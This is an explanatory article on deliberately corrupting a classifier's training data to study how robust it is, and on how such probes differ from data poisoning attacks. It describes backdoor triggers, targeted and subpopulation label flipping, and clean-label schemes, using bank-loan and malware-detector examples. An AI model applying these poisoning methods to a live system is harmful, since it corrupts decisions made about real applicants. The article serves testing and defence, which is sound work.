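# Changing a classifier's training data to diagnose its behaviour, and how this differs from data poisoning

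## What it means to test a classifier by changing its training data

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sends each message to the inbox or the junk folder. Other classifiers sort blood cells by type or match short stretches of DNA to the virus they came from. Programmers usually create the sorting rule by running a learning algorithm on examples whose classes people already know, rather than writing it by hand. The rule therefore depends on those examples, often in ways that nobody can work out by inspecting the finished program.

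One way to study that dependence is to interfere with it. A researcher changes some of the examples in a known way, runs the learning algorithm again and measures how the new classifier differs from the old one. The procedure has no settled name. *Training-data probe* is a convenient descriptive label for it, meaning a deliberate, recorded change to training data, made to learn how a classifier responds. Most probes make the data worse, and Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, give the practical reason: improving a dataset is expensive and often statistically problematic, while damaging one by a controlled amount is easy. (An adversary who damages somebody else's data for gain is carrying out a poisoning attack.)

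### The basic experiment

A spam filter might learn from 100 messages, 50 of them spam and 50 ordinary mail. Someone has given each message a label stating its class. The algorithm uses features, measurable properties of a message such as whether it contains the word "prize". The 100 labelled messages are the training set. Another 200 labelled messages, not used in training, are the test set.

The test set has to be separate because a classifier can score well on its own training examples by storing them. In Karr and Ruane's work with DNA, for example, one classifier got 91.8% of its training sequences right but about 86% of new ones.

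The researcher first trains a filter on the 100 messages as they stand, to serve as the clean baseline. "Clean" here means unaltered, not necessarily correct. The data-mining research group SCI2S points out in *Noisy Data in Data Mining* that nobody knows how many errors a real dataset contains to begin with. Next, the researcher copies the training set, picks five spam messages and five ordinary ones at random, and swaps their labels, which gives a corruption rate of 10%. The researcher then trains a second filter from scratch on the altered copy, using the same algorithm and settings. Finally, both filters classify the same 200 test messages, whose labels nobody has changed. Suppose the first gets 188 right and the second 180. On this run, the relabelling led to eight more errors, lowering accuracy by four percentage points.

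If the researcher had also corrupted a tenth of the test labels, even a perfect filter would have scored only 90%, and the researcher could not have told the filter's mistakes from errors in the test labels. SCI2S describes a method for datasets too small to set aside a test set. The researcher corrupts a copy of the whole dataset, divides the original and the copy into the same parts, trains on all but one part of the copy, and tests on the matching part of the original.

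A filter that works by counting words makes it easy to see how wrong labels reduce accuracy. Suppose "prize" appears in 20 of the 50 spam messages and 2 of the 50 ordinary ones, so its presence favours spam by ten to one. Two of the relabelled spam messages contain it, and none of the relabelled ordinary ones do, so the counts become 18 and 4 and the odds drop to four and a half to one. Suppose also that "invoice" favours ordinary mail by six to one, and that none of the ten relabelled messages contains it. The two classes are the same size and the filter counts only words that are present, so no other factor affects the result. The first filter would classify a new message containing both words as spam, by ten to six, but the filter trained with the ten wrong labels would classify it as ordinary mail, by six to four and a half.

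Karr and Ruane ran the experiment at full scale on the task of deciding which of three viruses a 101-letter DNA sequence came from, with 5,869 sequences for training and 6,000 for testing. They changed each letter of the training sequences to another letter with a set probability, retrained four kinds of classifier, and tested them on the unaltered test sequences. They repeated this for probabilities from 0 to 0.95. A plot of a performance measure against the amount of corruption is called a response curve. Accuracy fell in a nearly straight line, at about the same rate for all four classifiers, until the probability reached roughly 0.75. Accuracy then collapsed, as all four began to label almost every sequence as the same virus.

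Karr and Ruane leave open why the break falls at 0.75, but the likely reason is that DNA has four letters. If a changed letter is equally likely to become any of the other three, then at 0.75 every position is equally likely to hold any of the four letters, whatever it held before, and the training sequences carry no information about the virus. This would also explain why the break stayed at 0.75 when they used sequences of 200 letters and when they started from data they had already degraded. If this explanation is right, the collapse happens at 0.75 because of how the data was corrupted, not because the four classifiers share a weakness.

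The same steps can serve different purposes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) also train a classifier, alter its training data, retrain it and test it on clean images, but they present the work as a study of attacks.

### Changing the training data and changing the input

A more familiar kind of test changes the input to a classifier that has already been trained. For example, someone writes "pr1ze" for "prize" in an incoming message and checks whether the filter still catches it. This test-time change shows how one finished model behaves, while a training-time change shows how training produces models.

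Researchers can compare the two using KEEL's public *Attribute Noise data sets*, which include Spambase, a set of 4,597 emails with 57 features each. KEEL supplies every dataset in three versions, with random errors in the training features only, the test features only, or both, at levels from 5% to 20%.

The distinction matters because a classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, built a classifier from error-free data and tested it on objects with errors in their features. At high error rates, it did worse than an imperfect classifier built from data with a similar level of errors. Quinlan concluded that cleaning the features in a training set can be counterproductive if the same features will be unreliable when the classifier is used.

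Retraining also shifts the subject of a result from a single classifier to the learning algorithm that produced it. In the spam example, the experiment left the first filter unchanged and produced a second one. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) defines a classifier as a function that takes an example and returns a class, and a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. A company selling an instrument with a built-in blood-cell classifier cares about that one classifier. A company selling a mail program that keeps updating its junk filter from messages the user flags has to choose a learning algorithm, since each customer will end up with a different filter. Changing the training data is directly relevant to the mail company's choice, but it gives the instrument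 maker only indirect evidence, about how its classifier might have turned out.

The result also depends on more than the choice of algorithm. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few training examples can greatly change the classifier that some algorithms produce, especially decision trees. He also notes that a neural network starts from random values, so two runs on identical data can produce different classifiers. The algorithm's settings affect the result too. Karr and Ruane's standard procedure for trimming their decision tree left it with 549 end points, which they judged far too many, so they cut it to 61. Their neural network was a very small default version with one hidden unit per layer. They measured how these versions respond on this DNA problem, and a larger network might respond quite differently.

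### How five common classifiers learn

Most of the published evidence concerns five kinds of classifier, and they use their training data in different ways.

Naive Bayes estimates the probability of each feature in each class by counting how often it occurs there. To classify a new example, it multiplies the probabilities of the example's features in each class by how common that class is, then picks the class with the highest product. It is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another within each class. The word-counting filter above is a simple naive Bayes classifier.

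A decision tree classifies an example with a series of tests on single features, such as "does the message contain a link?" To build the tree, the training algorithm picks the test that best separates the classes, divides the training examples by their results, and repeats this within each group until the group is all of one class or further tests seem unlikely to help.

A random forest classifies by taking a vote among many decision trees. The algorithm grows each tree from a different random sample of the training set and considers only a random selection of the features at each split. The trees therefore differ, and their mistakes tend to cancel out.

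A support vector machine treats each example as a point in space, with one dimension per feature. In its basic form, it places a flat boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap, with a penalty for points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Only those points and the ones on the edge of the gap determine where the boundary goes.

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error on the training examples.

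### Where the method comes from

Statisticians studied a more general form of this question before machine learning researchers did. Robust statistics studies how far an estimate moves when some of the data are wrong. For example, the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and median of 12. If someone types 140 instead of 14, the mean rises to 37.2 but the median stays at 12. The same question applies to a classifier, although it is a much more complicated estimate than a median. In the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians worked out how the error rates of a simple linear classifier change when some of its training cases are labelled with the wrong class.

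In machine learning, Quinlan gave an early demonstration that is small enough to check by hand. The training set consists of 14 Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and labelled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. A decision tree with 8 nodes (counting both tests and end points) classifies all of them correctly, and it classifies every overcast morning as suitable. If one overcast morning is given the wrong label, the tree needs two more tests to separate it from the other three overcast mornings, and the smallest tree that fits the data grows to 12 nodes. The added branches only fit the labelling error.

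Quinlan also measured the effect on a larger task, with 551 objects and 39 two-valued features. At a 5% noise level, each affected value had a 5% chance of being replaced at random, possibly by itself. Noise in the labels gave an error rate of 2.6%, noise in the single most sensitive feature 1.3%, and noise in all the features at once 11.9%. When all 39 features are noisy, a 5% level means about two replaced values per object, which is far more noise than a 5% chance of one replaced label. Quinlan also tested each tree on freshly corrupted copies of the same objects, so the feature results combine the effects of noise in training and at test time.

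Theory followed soon after. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Now and then a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller has contraband that someone else hid in the bag. In their model each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the rest, and η is below one half. Consider a rule that is truly wrong on a fraction d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong, which adds up to

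d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees more often. With 10% of labels wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 10% of them and a rule with a 20% error rate disagrees with 26%. So, given enough examples, choosing the rule that disagrees least with the faulty labels will still find a good one. The number of examples needed to guarantee this grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 times the noise-free number at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

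This result has limits. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, and real algorithms often return a different rule. The errors must also be random. Angluin and Laird contrast their model with one in which an adversary picks the errors, where the tolerable error rate is far lower. Still, random label errors were simple to generate and analyse, and by the time of *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998), they had become a common set-up for both experiments and theory.

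Errors in features received less attention. In 2004, Zhu and Wu measured the effects of label errors and feature errors separately and found, according to SCI2S's summary, that feature errors do more harm in the features most closely correlated with the class. By then the experiment had roughly its present form, and researchers had borrowed the term "robustness" from statistics for what it measures. SCI2S defines an algorithm as robust to the extent that the models it builds from corrupted data resemble those it builds from clean data. A perfectly robust algorithm can still be useless, like a spam filter that sends every message to the inbox regardless of its training data.

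## How a diagnostic probe differs from a poisoning attack

A bank's tester and an intruder can make the same change to a file of past loans. Suppose the file holds 10,000 loans, 8,000 labelled "repaid" and 2,000 labelled "defaulted". Each person picks 5% of each class at random and swaps the labels. This relabels 400 repaid loans as defaults and 100 defaults as repaid, so the recorded default rate rises from 20% to 23%. If the two people pick the same rows, their files will be identical, and a learning algorithm will treat both the same way.

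The difference must therefore lie outside the data, and the usual definitions base it on who made the change and why. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines poisoning as interference by an adversary during a model's training stage. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Attack Method and Examples* describes it as an adversary deliberately tampering with training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) refers to "malicious samples". Someone who has only the altered file can't use these definitions to tell a probe from an attack.

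### The same change in two roles

Suppose the bank's classifier estimates each applicant's chance of default, and the bank turns down anyone above 15%. With random label errors, a group of borrowers with a true default rate of d has a recorded rate of 0.05 + 0.9d, by the same arithmetic as in Angluin and Laird's model. A group with a true rate of 12% has a recorded rate of 15.8%, so a classifier that learns the recorded rates accurately will lead the bank to reject that group. In effect, the bank's cutoff has dropped from a true default rate of 15% to about 11%.

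The tester makes the change in a copy of the training data and trains a second classifier on it. The bank learns that a 5% rate of random labelling errors would lead it to refuse customers it wants, and it keeps lending with the original classifier. The intruder makes the change in the live file, perhaps with a password stolen from the firm that reports repayments. The next time the bank retrains its classifier, it starts refusing real applicants. Nobody at the bank has a list of the altered rows, and the staff may attribute the rise from 20% to 23% to a downturn in the economy.

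| | The bank's tester | The intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To learn how label errors affect lending | To change the bank's decisions |
| Permission | The person responsible for the data approves the test | None |
| Knowledge of the system | Usually complete | Usually partial |
| Choice of examples | Often random, to imitate ordinary errors | Whichever seem likely to serve the goal |
| Concealment | None: the tester lists every changed row | The intruder hides the changes, and often their effects |
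| What each measures | The shift from a clean baseline, on clean test loans | Whether the bank makes the decision the intruder wants |
| The altered model | Stays in the test system until the tester deletes it | Goes into use |

The most reliable way to tell a diagnostic probe from a poisoning attack is to check whether the change to the data was permitted and what happens to the altered model. The other rows describe what usually happens, with exceptions.

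### What attackers want and what they can change

Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 poisoning papers, uses these headings, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues draws on its framework. Both divide data poisoning attacks into three kinds, according to which of the model's later decisions the attacker wants to spoil.

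An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the classifier worse for everyone, until its owner can no longer rely on it. The intruder who swaps 500 labels at random is attempting a crude version of this. Vassilev and colleagues note that such an attack may need to flip the labels on a large share of the data, and that owners can usually detect the damage by monitoring measures such as accuracy.

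In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to get one or a few cases wrong and to handle all others as before. For example, the attacker might want a bank's classifier to approve one particular loan.

In a backdoor attack, the intruder plants a trigger in the training data, for example by adding 50 invented loans, all for exactly $13,370 and all labelled "repaid". If the classifier learns to link that amount with repayment, the bank may approve anyone who later asks to borrow it. This is the only kind of attack in the NIST taxonomy that requires control over both the training data and the inputs the classifier receives later.

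Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Some attackers can change labels, while others can only supply examples that somebody else will label, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. For example, a group of fraudsters could influence a bank's training data without breaking into its systems by taking out a series of small loans under similar invented profiles and repaying them all. The bank would correctly label these loans "repaid", and the group could then apply for a large loan with the same kind of profile.

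Several real attacks have relied on this sort of ordinary access. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list cases where the system's owner had in effect given outsiders that control. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter, which Google continually updated from new mail. Other attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the malware-checking service VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

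### What each side knows

The tester usually has the whole training set, the algorithm and its settings, while attackers vary more in what they know and have access to. Researchers often call attackers "white-box" if they know everything about the system and "black-box" if they know almost nothing, but most real attackers fall in between. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe this middle ground with the FAIL model, named after the initials of its four questions.

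- Features: which of the properties the classifier uses does the attacker know about? An intruder might know that the bank looks at income but not that it looks at how often an applicant's balance falls below zero.
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the learning algorithm and its settings?
- Instances: how many of the actual training examples does the attacker have?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change? An applicant can misstate an income more easily than alter a credit bureau's records.

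The answers matter because an attacker who lacks part of the system has to try out the attack on a substitute. Suciu and colleagues tested this on Drebin, a support vector machine that sorts Android apps into harmless and malicious. Their simulated attacker tried to get a particular malicious app classified as harmless by adding harmless apps to the training data. Each added app had a few of the malicious app's features, so that the detector would learn to associate those features with harmless apps.

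When the attacker knew only 20% of Drebin's features, 79% of the attacks appeared to work on the attacker's own substitute classifier, but only 3% worked on the real one. With 60% of the features, the figures were 77% and 12%. An attacker who knew everything succeeded half the time. Partial knowledge made the attacks weaker and the attacker overconfident. The bank's tester avoids this problem by retraining the bank's real algorithm on its real data.

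Limits on leverage also protected some systems. One classifier used Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals would exploit. The attacker could write posts but could not edit the databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. Against a system that predicted data breaches, the success rate was 5% for an attacker with limited leverage and 63% for one with more. Against an image classifier, however, an attacker who could alter three quarters of each image did slightly better than one who could alter all of it, with success rates of 78% and 70%. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller alterations, which made the planted images less conspicuous. A tester imitating a weak attacker therefore can't assume that limiting the attacker's leverage will reduce the damage.

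However, how much someone knows about a system does not show whether they are probing or attacking it. A dishonest employee may know as much as a tester, and a tester may deliberately work with partial knowledge to see what an outsider could do. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to test systems against the worst case and evaluate defences.

### Which examples each side changes

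Random flipping suits a tester who wants to know about ordinary mistakes, but it would be a poor choice for an intruder who wants a loan. Suppose the intruder's application resembles 120 past loans in the file, of which 48, or 40%, defaulted. The bank's cutoff is 15%. Flipping 5% of labels at random would raise the recorded default rate to about 41%, making approval slightly less likely. But if the intruder relabels 36 of the 48 defaults as repaid, the recorded rate falls to 10%, and a classifier that learns this pattern will approve the loan.

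The second change affects 0.36% of the file instead of 5%. It lowers the overall default rate only from 20% to 19.64%, and would hardly change the bank's average accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call this type of attack subpopulation poisoning. On tabular data like the bank's, an attacker can do this by flipping labels, with little knowledge of the model, though larger groups require more changes.

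*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) introduces a tool that estimates the fewest training labels that must change before a linear classifier could give a chosen example a chosen label. In one case, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to make the classifier read an image as a "4".

Theory gives a reason for the gap between random and chosen errors. Angluin and Laird's guarantee covers only random label errors, not errors an adversary picks. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* (2023), makes the broader point that most learning algorithms assume random noise, an assumption that malicious users try to break.

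An attacker who picks the examples can also hide the effect. Suciu and colleagues measure this with the performance drop ratio, the poisoned classifier's performance divided by the clean classifier's. When their all-knowing attacker targeted the Drebin malware detector, a successful attack used an average of 77 planted apps out of more than 70,000 training examples, and the ratio stayed at 0.99. A tester who measured only average performance would see almost no change, even though the detector now passed the malicious app. To find this weakness, the tester has to check the decisions an attacker would care about.

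Testers can also choose damaging examples, and some use a worst-case search to find them. So the way the changes were selected, whether carefully or at random, doesn't prove that they came from an attacker or a tester.

### Cases near the boundary

Academic papers often use the word "attack" for experiments that harm nobody. Khan and Abusager present their experiments on images as attacks. Bhargava and Stamp's *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, which eCampusOntario's chapter draws on, uses both a diagnostic term, "robustness", and "attack" in its title. Researchers who alter their own copy of a public dataset, train their own classifier and publish what they did are running a probe, even if they call it an attack.

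The name given to a study can still mislead readers about its result. If the researchers flipped labels at random, they measured tolerance of random errors, and a real attacker might do much more damage with the same number of changes. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far from the most harmful ones. Finding the most harmful set of flips is computationally intractable in general, so attackers and researchers use approximate methods. Studies can also overstate the danger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that the published success of poisoning attacks often depended on particular, sometimes unrealistic, choices of network and training procedure. It is therefore safer to classify a study by whether the researchers had authority over the data and the model and, separately, by how they chose the changes.

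Research can also affect systems outside the laboratory. Suciu and colleagues trained their classifiers on their own copies of the data. But to test whether antivirus tools would accept their planted apps as harmless, they built 19,632 modified apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the same public service that attackers had misled with ransomware samples. The risk was probably low, because the modified apps were existing programs with some extra entries in the file that lists an app's permissions and components. Still, other people use VirusTotal's verdicts as training labels, so this part of the study was less isolated than the rest.

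Authorised red teams are harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. The bank might hire a team to behave like the intruder in nearly every respect, including starting with little knowledge, picking the most harmful labels, and hiding its work from the staff who monitor the data. The team would still be running a probe if a responsible manager had approved the plan, the team kept a list of its changes, and no altered model made decisions about customers.

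The last condition is the most likely to be broken. A red team testing the bank's monitoring has a reason to put altered records into the live system. It can reduce the danger by secretly marking the records and having a colleague remove them before the next retraining. If the colleague misses any, applicants may be refused loans because of a test. The manager had the authority to experiment with the bank's data, but the applicants never agreed to take part.

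Accidental errors fall outside both categories because nobody changed the data on purpose. Drebin contains an example. Of the 19,632 modified apps, 7,785 came from programs that the dataset listed as harmless but that VirusTotal classed as malicious by the time of the study. Suciu and colleagues think the likely reason is that antivirus products had learned to detect those programs after Drebin's creators assigned the labels. These errors all label malware as harmless and probably affect some kinds of malware more than others, so they could do more harm than the same number of random flips. The NIST taxonomy leaves out flaws that arise without an adversary, but the classifier's owner still has to deal with them. A probe can show how much harm such errors would do.

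### If nobody can see intent

A sceptic might object that this distinction rests on intent, which nobody can observe or determine from the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if the training data links loans of exactly $13,370 to repayment, an attacker may have planted that link, or people who borrow that amount may really repay more often.

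But the bank does not need to read anyone's mind to recognise a proper test. It can check four things.

- Authorisation: did someone with responsibility for the data approve this change before it happened?
- Records: is there a list of the altered rows and their original values, so that another person could reverse the change?
- Isolation: did the altered data and every model trained on it stay away from the live system?
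- Disposal: did the tester delete them afterwards, or mark them so clearly that nobody could mistake them for the originals?

Suppose an investigator compares the live loan file with a backup and finds 500 swapped labels. If an approved test plan lists the same 500 rows, a test has probably leaked into the live system, and the bank can restore the labels from the list. If no plan exists, the bank should treat the change as a possible attack while also looking for an innocent fault, and it has to work out which records caused the damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces a wrong decision back to the training examples responsible.

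The four checks also catch carelessness. If the tester leaves the altered copy in a shared folder and a colleague trains the next live classifier on it, customers are harmed just as they would be by the intruder. Knowing that the tester meant well doesn't prevent this harm, so the copy needs to be disposed of properly.

A dishonest insider could try to pass off an attack as a test by writing the plan afterwards. The bank can make this harder by having someone other than the tester keep the approvals and access logs. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls and records of where data came from to protect against targeted poisoning, and an honest tester could use the same records to prove what happened.

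The checks are much better at confirming a test than at exposing an attack. The fraudsters who repaid their small loans didn't alter any existing records or bypass any controls. A comparison with the backup would show only new loans with correct labels, just like those of honest customers. The bank might discover the scheme only after the large loan went unpaid. To show that the borrowers had worked together, it would then need evidence from outside the training data, such as a shared address or bank account.

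## Choosing what to change, where and how much

Random label swaps, like those of the bank's tester, show how careless record-keeping would affect the classifier. They are much less useful if the worry is that staff at one branch forget to report defaults, or that a form lets self-employed applicants skip the income question. Each problem needs a different change to the training data, so the tester has to decide what to alter, in which examples, and in how many.

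### Changing labels

Symmetric label flipping gives examples of every class a wrong label with the same probability. It suits questions about clerical errors, which are unrelated to the case being recorded. One-sided label flipping suits questions about habitual mistakes. For example, staff might sometimes record a defaulted loan as repaid but never the reverse. The labelling errors in the Drebin malware collection were also all in one direction, and Nettleton and colleagues used one-sided flips when comparing classifiers.

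A label transition matrix describes both kinds of flip exactly. It gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. With two classes, A and B, it has four entries:

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly A | 1 − a | a |
| Truly B | b | 1 − b |

Symmetric flipping sets a and b equal, and one-sided flipping sets one of them to zero. With K classes, symmetric flipping at rate δ keeps the right label with probability 1 − δ and changes it to each wrong label with probability δ/(K − 1). Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, use one matrix row per true class, as here. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use one column per true class. The entries for a true class always add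 up to 1, so a reader can work out which layout a paper uses.

Writing out the matrix also makes clear what "20% noise" means. Some programs replace each chosen label with a random class, which may be the original one. With two classes, choosing 20% of the labels then changes only about 10% of all labels.

With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong labels the tester uses. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) includes pairwise flipping, which replaces each flipped label with the next class on the list. If there are ten classes and the tester flips 60% of the labels, symmetric flipping still leaves the right label as the most common one in each class, at 40% against about 7% for each wrong label. With pairwise flipping, 60% of each class gets the same wrong label, so an algorithm that learned the data perfectly would learn the wrong class. The order of the list is also usually arbitrary.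 In a set of handwritten digits, pairwise flipping labels 4s as 5s, although people are more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9.

### How flips change the class balance

The matrix also gives the class balance after the change. If the true shares of the two classes are π_A and π_B, the share recorded as A is

π_A(1 − a) + π_B b.

For the bank's file this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so the recorded default rate rose to 23%. *DELTA* (2025) solves the same equations for the true class shares, given the recorded shares and the matrix.

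Symmetric flipping therefore moves unequal classes towards equal size. One-sided flipping can change which class is the majority. If a training set has 100 examples of class A and 50 of class B, relabelling half of the As as B leaves 50 examples labelled A and 100 labelled B. A third of the labels are now wrong and the majority class has changed, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

After the one-sided flip, an ideal classifier, which learns the label probabilities perfectly and chooses the likelier label, would call almost everything B and get only about a third of a normal test set right. If an example's features give it a probability p of truly being B, the probability that its label is B after the flip is p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p, which is above one half whenever p is above zero. The table gives the same calculation for other changes to the 150 examples. Its last column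 shows how probable B has to be before the ideal classifier chooses it.

| Change | Labelled A | Labelled B | Wrong labels | B chosen when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Symmetric flips, a third of each class | 84 | 66 | 50 | 50% |
| One-sided flips, half of A | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 25 flips in each direction | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Removal of 75 As | 25 | 50 | 0 | 20% |

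Three of these changes produce 50 wrong labels but have quite different effects. Symmetric flipping leaves the best rule unchanged, in line with Angluin and Laird's result. Flipping 25 labels in each direction preserves the class balance, but it mislabels half of the smaller class and only a quarter of the larger one, so the ideal classifier never chooses B. When the classes are unequal, a tester can preserve either the balance or the best rule, but not both.

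The last row is a control for the one-sided test. Removing 75 As produces the same reversed majority with no wrong labels, and it moves the cutoff from 50% to 20%. The label errors account for the rest of the shift. Since removal also halves the training set, the tester should compare the resulting classifier with one trained on 50 As and 25 Bs, a set of the same size with the original balance.

### Choosing examples by difficulty

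A transition matrix gives every member of a class the same chance of being mislabelled. In practice, people mislabel hard cases more often than easy ones. Islam and colleagues create such errors by damaging the inputs. They degrade an image, run a pool of trained classifiers on it, and average the results to get a probability for each label. Lowering the contrast makes a dog look more like a black cat, and adding specks to the open top of a 4 makes it look more like a 9. The method also works on tables, where they delete or distort values.

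They then tested training methods designed to handle wrong labels, including Co-Teaching and DivideMix. These methods failed in ways they did not when imperfect raters had produced a similar share of wrong labels. So the corruption rate alone doesn't determine how hard a dataset is to learn from.

An approach that takes less computation is to rank the examples by their distance from a clean classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to the other. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses a support vector machine to compare flipping the labels of the nearest examples, the farthest examples and a random selection. Flipping the nearest labels roughly imitates honest mistakes about borderline cases. Flipping the farthest produces blatant errors, such as an obvious spam message labelled as ordinary mail. According to *Label Sanitization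 against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), a determined attacker is likely to choose distant points because they do the most damage. But these points stand out from others with the same label, and the paper's proposed defence relabels them to match their neighbours.

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, flipped the labels of the farthest examples for six kinds of classifier, at rates from 5% to 25%. With 15% of the labels flipped in Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, accuracy fell by 12.28 percentage points for a decision tree, 17.52 for a random forest and 56.07 for a form of naive Bayes. They conclude that decision trees and random forests resist the attack best.

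This ranking is weak evidence. "Distance" was defined differently for each classifier, such as the depth an example reached in a decision tree or a score from the boundary formula in a support vector machine, so the six classifiers may have learned from different corrupted data. The forest had only three trees. Many of the published Iris accuracies fit a test set of 57 flowers, and if that was its size, the gap between the tree and the forest is three flowers. The class balance also shifted. In a set of skin-lesion images, the largest class fell from 76% of the training data to 64% at the 15% rate. Paracha and colleagues did not flip the same number of labels at random for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage came from choosing distant examples.

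### Changing features and removing examples

Attribute noise suits questions about faulty measurements and broken software. *JENGA*, by Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, describes a program with such errors built in. It can delete values, swap values between two columns, multiply numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, add random noise, or garble characters in text. The multiplication imitates mistakes such as recording milliseconds instead of seconds. The user picks a column, the fraction of rows to damage, and a rule for choosing the rows.

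The rule can pick rows completely at random, according to another column, or according to the value it will damage. For missing values, statisticians call these cases "missing completely at random", "missing at random" and "missing not at random". Suppose a bank's records lack some incomes. A computer fault might delete them completely at random. If self-employed people skip the question more often, whatever they earn, the gaps depend on the employment column. If people leave the question blank because their incomes are low, the gaps depend on the missing value itself. Filling those gaps with the average income would make poor applicants look better off than they are.

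Schelter and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether someone has a high income by deleting 1%, 10%, 50% or 99% of the values in one column, repeating each test ten times. Missing values for marital status did the most harm, while missing values for type of employer hardly mattered. A tester should therefore delete values from several columns, one at a time, before concluding that a classifier tolerates missing data. The deletions in this study were made at test time, but a tester can introduce the same kinds of error into a copy of the training set.

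The tester should also damage the raw data, before any cleaning step. Schelter and colleagues describe an engineer whose code replaced missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. A test that started from the cleaned table would have missed this error.

Values in real data are seldom missing at random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns and tried to predict from the other columns which values would be missing. For 91% of the incomplete columns, their predictions had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Deleting values according to group therefore imitates ordinary bad data better than deleting them at random.

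Removing whole examples shows what happens when some cases never reach the dataset. A bank has no repayment record for people it turned away, and police records contain few crimes from streets that nobody patrols. Removing examples from one group imitates this kind of selection bias. Removing the same number at random makes a good comparison, since it shows how much of the harm comes simply from having less data. (Testers can also add a trigger to some examples, which the section on single examples and planted patterns covers.)

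### Choosing how much to change

A useful range of corruption rates starts near the error rate the data probably has already. The most direct way to estimate that rate is to have an expert recheck a random sample of labels. De Juan and colleagues estimate it from the faulty labels alone. They train a model to pick out the examples that look most clearly like one class, then count their labels. If 400 loans look clearly repaid and 12 of them are labelled "defaulted", the estimated error rate for repaid loans is 3%. A smaller selection contains fewer true defaults but makes the estimate less precise. The method assumes that errors depend only on the true class. If staff mostly mislabel difficult cases, the clear ones will probably give too low an estimate.

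Existing label errors also combine with the added ones. If 3% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong and the tester flips a random 5%, the final error rate is 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.7%, rather than 8%, because a few of the flips correct existing errors. The point marked "0%" on the tester's response curve therefore represents an error rate of 3%.

For such a dataset, a tester might add 1%, 3% and 6% of errors, then perhaps 12%, 25% and 40% to see how the algorithm breaks down. The low rates matter most for practical decisions. A collapse at 75%, like the one in Karr and Ruane's DNA experiment, can help explain an algorithm but is of little use to a bank whose records are 3% wrong.

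Reports should give both fractions and absolute counts. A rate of 5% means about seven examples in a set of 150 and 2,250 in a set of 45,000. A response curve built on seven flips depends heavily on which seven the tester chose. A fraction of the whole dataset can also make a concentrated change look harmless. The intruder who wanted a loan relabelled only 0.36% of the bank's file, but this included three quarters of the defaults among similar applicants.

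The report also has to state what the fraction is a fraction of. Flipping 50 labels in the earlier example changes a third of the dataset but half of class A. Attribute noise can be counted by value or by row. When Quinlan gave each of 39 features a 5% chance of replacement, about 86% of the rows had at least one feature selected for replacement. The noise level was therefore 5% by value but about 86% by row.

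### Searching for harmful but realistic errors

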